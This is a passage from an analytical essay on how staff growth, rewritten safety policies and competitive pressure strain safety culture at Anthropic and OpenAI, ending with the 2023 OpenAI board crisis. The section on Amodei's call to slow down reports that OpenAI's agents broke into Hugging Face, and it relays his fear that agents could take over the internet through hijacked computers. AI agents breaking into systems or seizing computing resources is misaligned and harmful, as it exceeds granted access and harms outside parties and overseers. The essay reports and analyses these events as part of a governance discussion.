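A much simpler calculation, which is separate from Harrison and Carroll's model and uses invented numbers, shows how quickly growth can dilute a culture. Suppose a company starts the year with 100 employees, loses 10 of them and ends the year with 200. It must have hired 110 people, so 55% of its staff are in their first year. In general, if g is yearly growth and a is the share of staff who leave:

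share of staff in their first year = (g + a) / (1 + g)

In this example, growth affects the share of newcomers much more than departures do. If the company doubles in size and loses 10% of its staff, newcomers make up 55% of the company. If it loses 20% instead, their share rises only to 60%. If it grows by 50% and loses 10%, their share is 40%.

Suppose each employee has a score for commitment to safety, where 1 is complete commitment. Existing staff average 0.9 and recruits arrive at 0.5. Recruits learn from their colleagues and close half of the gap in their first year, ending it at 0.7. If recruits make up 55% of staff, the company's new average is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.7, or 0.79. The next year's recruits also arrive at 0.5, but they end the year lower than the previous intake because their colleagues average only 0.79. After three years the company's average is about 0.65.

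With s for the share of newcomers and k for the part of the gap that colleagues close, the distance between the company's average and the recruits' starting score is multiplied every year by:

1 − s(1 − k)

With s = 0.55 and k = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.725, so the company loses more than a quarter of its remaining advantage over its recruits each year. If colleagues close nine tenths of the gap instead (k = 0.9), the multiplier is 0.945 and the average after three years is about 0.84.

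| Company | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly, colleagues close half the gap | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Same, but grows 50% a year | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Same as the first, but recruits arrive at 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Same as the first, but colleagues close nine tenths of the gap | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

With these numbers, good induction helps most, followed by hiring more committed people and then halving the growth rate. Other numbers could change the order.

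The calculation assumes that people who leave are typical of the staff. It is too pessimistic if the least committed leave, as Schneider expected, and too optimistic if the most worried resign in protest. It also assumes that nobody changes after the first year, but newcomers may keep learning, or veterans may drift towards the newcomers' view.

Treating growth and induction as independent is probably the biggest mistake. A company that grows 20% a year and loses 10% of its staff has three experienced employees for every newcomer. A company that doubles in a year with the same losses has fewer than one, so many recruits will learn the job from somebody who started a few months earlier. Colleagues are therefore least likely to close nine tenths of the gap in a fast-growing company, where the need is greatest.

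An average also doesn't account for who makes the decisions. A company that averages 0.65 could release models carefully if the people in charge of testing are at 0.95, and one that averages 0.84 could be reckless if its head of product is at 0.3.

### Anthropic's growth from seven founders to 5,300 staff

Anthropic grew from its seven founders to roughly 50 people in the summer of 2022 and around 500 in May 2024, according to TIME. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to thezvi, who took the figure from the company's prospectus. Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure of 3,500 for October was probably out of date. Anthropic's headcount has doubled about every seven or eight months on average since the summer of 2022.

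Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in February 2026 and 5,300 in September. Even if nobody left, at least 2,800 of the September employees, or 53%, had joined in less than eight months. The invented company takes a year to reach a similar share of newcomers.

Anthropic has been good at keeping its early staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported May 2025 research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% a year and OpenAI about 18%.

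These figures are encouraging, but they cover people hired before most of the growth. Many of those people also had an incentive to stay because they held shares that were rising fast. The listing in November 2026 may weaken that incentive for the longest-serving employees, who will be able to afford to leave once they can sell.

Anthropic's prospectus lists rapid growth among the threats to its culture. Companies give investors this warning so often that it is weak evidence of what the founders believe, but it does mean that nobody at Anthropic can claim the problem was unforeseeable. The prospectus also defines a "Company Purpose": to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a Los Angeles Times column, counts 42 uses of the term in 318 pages and compares it with "Don't be evil", the motto from Google's early days as a public company.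 Seven years after Google's listing, the US Federal Trade Commission charged it with deceiving consumers about their privacy. Google settled that case and a second privacy case, which cost it $22.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing in either. The comparison can't show that growth caused the alleged violations, but it is a fair reminder that a company can keep its motto long after its behaviour has changed.

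The most direct evidence about Anthropic's culture comes from *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which Fortune published nine days after the listing. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of the early staff had come from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and came to treat AI as one of the most neglected dangers. They needed little persuading that safety mattered, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

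Three former employees are a small sample of those who have left a company this size, and people who leave are often unhappier than those who stay. Their claim is also fairly modest, since "at times struggled" is compatible with a culture that is still stronger than its competitors'. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. This describes the company's aims but doesn't address the claim that growth has made the culture harder to maintain. Anthropic could address that claim by publishing separate staff survey results for longer-serving and newer employees.

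Nolan also reported that some prominent figures in AI safety had turned against Anthropic before the listing. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI and now helps set standards for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. Some critics may single out Anthropic because they think it will build the most powerful system first, a reason that has little to do with how careful it is compared with other companies.

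The split could still change who applies. If the people most worried about AI stop wanting to work at Anthropic, it will have to recruit people who care less about safety or who trust the company more. In the illustration, if recruits' starting score falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the average after three years is 0.65 instead of 0.78.

### OpenAI after ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar expansion earlier, growing from about 375 employees in January 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT, to more than 3,000 by the middle of 2025. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the staff grew from a little over 1,000 to over 3,000 in his year there, and that by the end he was in the top 30% by length of service. This matches the formula, since a company that triples in size and loses 10% of its original staff has 70% newcomers.

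French-Owen wrote that growing this fast broke almost everything about how OpenAI worked, including reporting lines, hiring and product releases. But he thought the company took safety more seriously than outsiders assumed. Most of the safety work he saw dealt with practical harms such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and less of it with systems that seek power. He was one engineer working mainly on a coding product, so he may have seen little of the work on power-seeking systems.

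His account suggests that growth may have changed what people at OpenAI meant by safety more than how much they cared about it. With hundreds of millions of users, urgent and visible harms arise constantly, and a company will hire people to deal with them. Founding employees who worried mainly about human extinction could think the company had become less serious about safety, while the new staff could reasonably think they were doing the actual safety work.

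Anthropic has grown slightly faster than OpenAI did at a similar size. OpenAI's staff grew about eightfold in the 29 months after January 2023, and Anthropic's grew more than tenfold in the 28 months after May 2024. Judged by growth alone, Anthropic's culture should be in more trouble than OpenAI's, but Anthropic retains staff better and still employs all seven of its founders, whereas OpenAI has lost founders such as Ilya Sutskever.

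Growth in staff may not be the main cause of the change in culture. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 opinion piece, argued that AI companies were becoming more like ordinary technology companies because only conventional investors could pay for the next generation of models. It predicted that Anthropic would eventually face the same conflict as OpenAI. Nolan's report fits this prediction, but it would also fit if too many people had arrived too quickly. Money and staff grew together at both companies, so their histories can't show which was the main cause. If it was money, slower hiring would have done little to protect either culture.

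### How exceptions become normal

A culture can also weaken without anyone new arriving, because people get used to breaking their own rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book, examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold. The shuttle broke apart shortly after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

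The cause was a failed seal in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings closed the joints between the rocket's segments, and the engineers who designed the joints expected hot gas never to damage them. In 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a damaged ring. Engineers investigated, concluded that the joint had enough margin to cope, and approved the next flight. When later flights came back with more damage, they did the same again. Vaughan found a sequence that kept repeating:

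1. Engineers notice a sign of danger.
2. They officially acknowledge that the risk has increased.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which makes the next acceptance easier.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had come to expect O-ring damage that would have alarmed the shuttle's original designers. Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that those procedures had gradually turned an anomaly into an acceptable risk. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. She also described "structural secrecy", in which specialisation and layers of hierarchy keep people from understanding what others in the same organisation know. Specialisation and hierarchy both increase as a company grows.

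Growth makes normalisation easier because newcomers take the latest practice as the starting point. Suppose an AI company cuts the time it spends testing each new model by 10%, six times in a row, leaving the testing period at about half its original length. An employee who joined just before the last release has seen only one small cut, and at a company that doubles every year, at least half the staff joined within the past year. New employees might also be the first to notice something strange, because they haven't had time to get used to it. Whether this helps depends on how colleagues react when they ask about it.

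Reports about testing times at OpenAI are the closest match to Vaughan's account. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

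If OpenAI is right that a faster test can be equally thorough, the shorter testing period isn't deviance. But the engineers Vaughan studied also had technical reasons for every step, many of them good. A record of what testers skipped each time, and whether anyone went back to check, would distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI has not published one. The changes Greg Brockman described after the Hugging Face break-in are evidence against a complete normalisation. But Vaughan's theory is mainly about the period before an accident, when the warning signs still look harmless.

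The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The company's best-known retreat, weakening its pledge to pause development, was a public and deliberate revision of a written rule. It could be the kind of official acceptance that Vaughan described, but one revision isn't enough to show a pattern. Nolan's sources described a culture under strain, but they didn't describe a rule that employees had stopped following.

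The pace of work gives Anthropic a reason to look for such a pattern. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported that Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Twice as many development cycles in a year would mean twice as many occasions to make a small exception and see nothing bad happen. Amodei compared the company's approach to driving at 90 miles an hour when it could drive at 200. He had also said that the earlier speed was 60, so by his comparison a speed that once looked fast now counts as restraint. That could be sensible if the company's safety measures have improved as much as its speed.

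### What founders can still do in a large company

Founders of a large company can still influence who joins. Anthropic's culture interview is one filter, and its pay policy may be another. When Meta offered AI researchers enormous salaries in 2025, Amodei refused to match them. He said it would be unfair to pay one person ten times more than an equally skilled colleague, and that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he thought money couldn't buy. According to TechRepublic, at least two engineers reportedly left Anthropic for Meta. The refusal probably kept out some people who cared mostly about money, at least until the value of Anthropic's shares began to attract them.

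Selective hiring slows growth, and an interviewer who asks about values may choose people who talk like the interviewer. To avoid the narrowness that Schneider warned about, a company could also hire some people from aviation or nuclear power who have never heard the founders' arguments but have seen how a serious accident happens.

Induction has the largest effect in the illustration, but a founder can do only part of it personally. Amodei can use talks to tell everyone at once what he thinks, but a newcomer won't learn from them what to do when a test gives a strange result at six in the evening. She'll learn that from the person at the next desk, so it helps to pair each recruit with an experienced colleague, and to slow hiring in teams that have none left to pair. A founder could also have new staff work through past decisions, including ones the company got wrong, with the people who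 made them.

New employees can learn to sound like their colleagues without becoming attached to the company. Researchers who analysed 10.24 million internal emails at a mid-sized technology company found that new employees who quickly adopted their colleagues' way of writing were less likely to lose their jobs, but no less likely to resign. If an AI company's recruits all talk fluently about catastrophic risk after a month, they may have learned little more than the vocabulary.

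Founders probably have the most influence through their choice of middle managers, as Schein's founder B did. With eight direct reports per manager, a company of 5,300 people needs about 660 first-line managers but only about 80 at the level above them. Seven founders could know those 80 managers well, even though none could know all 5,300 people. The founders could find out how each manager treated the last tester who asked for more time, and base promotions partly on that.

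## Safety commitments, competition and the power to revise them

Founders who can't talk to every tester can still write rules for them. In a safety framework, a company specifies which safeguards each dangerous capability requires and who will judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep filters on dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security measures against theft. Employees can apply these rules without knowing Dario Amodei's views on biological weapons.

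Other dangers, such as automated AI research, are harder to define. Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The company rewrote this threshold in April and July 2026 and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A rule this hard to apply leaves the person who interprets it with much of the freedom that the founder had before the rule existed.

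### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model.

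OpenAI's internal safety leaders make up its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the safeguards. OpenAI says the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but leadership makes the final decision. In practice, this means Sam Altman or a designated alternative, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Unlike the advisers, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The advisers' influence depends on how reluctant Altman is to overrule them, and outsiders would learn a lot from a count of how often he has done so.

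Anthropic divides the decision into more steps:

1. Its specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months.
2. Other employees criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
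4. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

Stokel-Walker wrote that it wasn't immediately clear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Under the policy, Amodei and the officer decide in ordinary cases, and the board hears about it afterwards. There is no procedure for a disagreement between the two. The officer could presumably refuse to sign, but would be refusing the person who runs the company.

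Amodei can't rewrite the policy alone. He and the officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. The trust can't veto changes, but it elects most of the directors who vote on them. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

Employees can report breaches anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. But in July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of people who must see the complete Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received them. Now Anthropic must share them with at least 200 people, less than 4% of its workforce as of September, and the rest get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it means fewer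 people can spot mistakes in the most important passages.

An outside firm is supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The check doesn't cover whether the decisions were good, so a founder could follow every step and still approve a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the company could take temporary measures to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. But it had to reach that level whatever its competitors did.

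Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which no company can get the result they all want by acting alone. If one company paused while others carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

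Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

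It will rarely be easy to tell whether these conditions hold, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the blog Tech Trenches, dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if all its competitors did too. It argued that at least one competitor would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to act on the pledge. The same objection applies to the second of these commitments. The first is better because Anthropic could meet it without its rivals' help, but only when it has a clear lead.

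The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic weakened a rule just as its models seemed close to triggering it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". However, crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, not automatically a pause, so the timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic was escaping an obligation.

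The argument for version 3.0 is that a modest promise the company will keep is better than one nobody expects it to keep. The new version also added requirements. Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead and grade itself on public goals, one of which was to become better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even if it proceeds. This would be unusually honest, but it would also be strange for employees to read such a statement and continue training the next model.

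The policy still has some practical effect. Just before its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, still condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

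### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

OpenAI attached conditions to lowering its standards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far its standards could fall, but not how often. If a rival lowered its standards twice, OpenAI could do the same and still keep slightly stronger safeguards each time.

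In the same revision, OpenAI gave less weight to the danger that models could persuade or manipulate people. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". He was speculating about the motive, but both changes made it easier to release a model.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI kept its requirements and can relax them after a public event, the release of a rival's model. Anthropic stopped promising to meet the higher standard alone, without waiting for a rival to take any specific action. However, Anthropic's board and trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on what competitors are doing, while OpenAI's leadership seems able to relax its requirements without anyone else's approval.

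### The argument from competition

Both companies argue, in roughly the same way, that if one company slows down alone, a less careful rival will take the lead, so slowing down doesn't reduce the danger and may increase it.

There is good evidence that holding back a model loses a company ground to competitors in the short run. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reported. He has also written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

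But a company that loses ground can regain it. Anthropic delayed its first chatbot in 2022 and let OpenAI launch first, yet by September 2026 the media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it as winning the race. Caution may even help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that applicants who want to seem a good cultural fit will praise a practice whether or not it affected their choice.

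The claim that a less careful company would take the lead is weaker, because each company can assume that it is the careful one. OpenAI and Anthropic can't both be right if each considers the other less careful. They may be thinking of xAI or Chinese developers instead, but if either OpenAI or Anthropic slowed down, the other might take the lead before those companies did, and little safety would be lost if it were nearly as careful.

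The claim also treats rivals' speed as fixed. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, though he thinks a leader can also pull others towards better practices. thezvi replies that Anthropic is competing on both speed and safety, and that its example encourages others to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as to copy its safeguards. If that is right, a leader that slowed down might ease some of the pressure on its rivals.

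Whether slowing alone reduces the danger depends on how the companies' risks combine. Suppose company A has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and company B has a 5% chance. These numbers are invented. If both carry on and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

If A stops and B's behaviour doesn't change, the chance falls to 5%. Stopping makes things worse only if it pushes B's risk above 6.9%. That could happen if B relied on A's safety research, or had been copying A's safeguards to compete for staff. B's risk could also fall, because B would have less reason to hurry.

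The answer is different if nobody else can compete once one company has built a very powerful system. The world then faces only the winner's risk, which is 2% for A and 5% for B, so A should try to win. The competition argument is therefore much stronger for people who expect a single winner. Anthropic's policy says that the overall risk depends on many developers, which fits the first calculation better.

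This reasoning is also a problem if every company uses it. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%, and it is still about 8.6% if one company stops. Each could truthfully report that stopping would make little difference, and all ten would continue. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it requires approval from its board and trust for this kind of reasoning.

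### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

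Amodei had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also wrote that every leading company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

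Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. This is less than a commitment to slow down, but it addresses a weakness of voluntary promises, that outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping them. Amodei wrote that the evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

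Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outsiders could later check whether OpenAI had kept Altman's promise, but Musk made no commitment on behalf of xAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the full plan.

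Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company in the lead. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei could still be right, because the leading company also has the most to lose from slowing down alone.

In the sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei reported what Anthropic had done on its own. It had postponed the start of training for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.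 Anthropic would also try out a rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas Amodei had hoped in September to gain "an extra year or two". The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days, which is at least close to his goal. These figures are upper limits, because a company could keep working with its older models during each wait.

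The blog Tech Trenches complained instead that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could check when training began. It accepted that there had been some delay, because Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed one of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter if they were free to publish the dates. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had started working with them.

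It is hard to estimate how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are, and Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but Tech Trenches pointed out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay.

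Amodei's proposed law would take some of these decisions away from founders, including himself. Regulators could block a company from training or releasing a model that didn't meet safety standards, and could extend the waiting period. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thought only a law could make every company comply. A law answers the competition argument better than any voluntary policy can, because a company doesn't fall behind its rivals by obeying rules that also bind them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that nobody would control the officials, and that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules. His objection is a reason to design the regulator carefully, but it would apply to most safety regulation, including the regulation of aircraft makers.

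Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement a few hours after the sequel, UA.News reported. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These would limit the final result rather than the speed of development, so they would do little to slow OpenAI in the meantime. OpenAI had paused some training earlier in the year, but it did so after failures in its own systems.

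### What employees learn from a revision

A company that never revised its safety rules would be foolish. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive testing every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. An employee could accurately describe this as learning from experience or as missing a deadline and then moving it. Anthropic reported the breach itself, which counts in its favour because a company that wanted people to get used to breaking rules would more likely have kept quiet.

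Version 3.0 is harder to defend as the result of learning. Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote its first policy in 2023, and it could have predicted that some might not pause. Its founders may have hoped that governments or other companies would adopt similar rules, and changed their minds when too few did, which would be an honest reason. But the main new fact, as employees are entitled to notice, was that keeping the promise might soon become expensive.

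Employees will also notice that the important changes at both companies made it easier to continue rather than pause. There are exceptions, such as the extra powers Anthropic gave its trust in April 2026. That month it also clarified that it could pause even where its commitments didn't require it, though any company is always free to do that. The current text promises to "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. A tester who wants to delay a launch needs a rule she can cite, and version 3.0 gives her fewer of them.

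Employees learned the opposite lesson from the delay in November. Amodei presented it as voluntary, so they saw their founder give up six weeks that he could have kept. By Schein's account, that should impress them more than any written policy. It also means that Anthropic's caution depends more on Amodei's judgement than it did under the old pledge. A successor who judged the competition differently could follow the same policy and train the next model on schedule.

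Most of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had never worked under the old pledge. For as long as they had been at the company, its policy had allowed it to continue developing AI if its rivals did, so they had not experienced the policy getting weaker.

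## OpenAI's board and the attempt to remove a founder

A written policy restrains a founder only if someone else can enforce it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had full legal power to do that. They dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November but agreed by the following Tuesday to take him back. The episode is still the clearest test of whether a board can discipline the founder of an AI company.

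### A board with no duty to investors

Altman testified in 2026 that he and the other founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should be in charge of AGI, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Elon Musk later wanted "total control" of a planned for-profit company and promised to reduce it over time. When the others asked what would happen to the company when he died, he said he might pass it on to his children. Altman doubted the promise because he had seen in start-ups that leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. Altman said this while defending himself against Musk, but his observation applies to any founder, including himself.

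From 2019 OpenAI raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, according to The Conversation (2026). In return it got a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment, but no seat on the nonprofit's board, which governed the whole organisation. The board's directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, and the independent directors held no shares.

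Altman and Greg Brockman held two of the board's six seats, so dismissing Altman required all four other directors to vote for it. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

That majority could easily have disappeared. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025, for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave the board and had at one point supported the idea (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, only three of the six directors would have been left to vote against him.

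Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Even a founder with a seat on the board thought he could challenge another founder only in secret. The secrecy probably made the vote possible, but it also left the directors with few allies when they announced the result.

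### From dismissal to return

The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement contained no examples. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours.

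Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house. In the New Yorker's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, he said his phone records showed more than 12 hours of calls a day. By Sunday, investors were trying to get him reinstated, according to *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023).

The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was initially excited but that practical obstacles ended the talks (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). He said that other directors were much more supportive of the merger than he was. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied publicly that this was false and that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic. The directors replaced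 Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. On 21 November the directors agreed that Altman would return.

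Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but Altman didn't win everything. D'Angelo, who had voted against him, stayed on as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Altman had to accept an outside review and did not get his seat back until March 2024. Microsoft, which had invested billions without getting a place on the board, gained a non-voting observer.

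### Why the directors gave way

One possible reason is that the directors never explained their decision. Staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Even Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times. She had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and the directors chose her to replace Altman, yet she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him.

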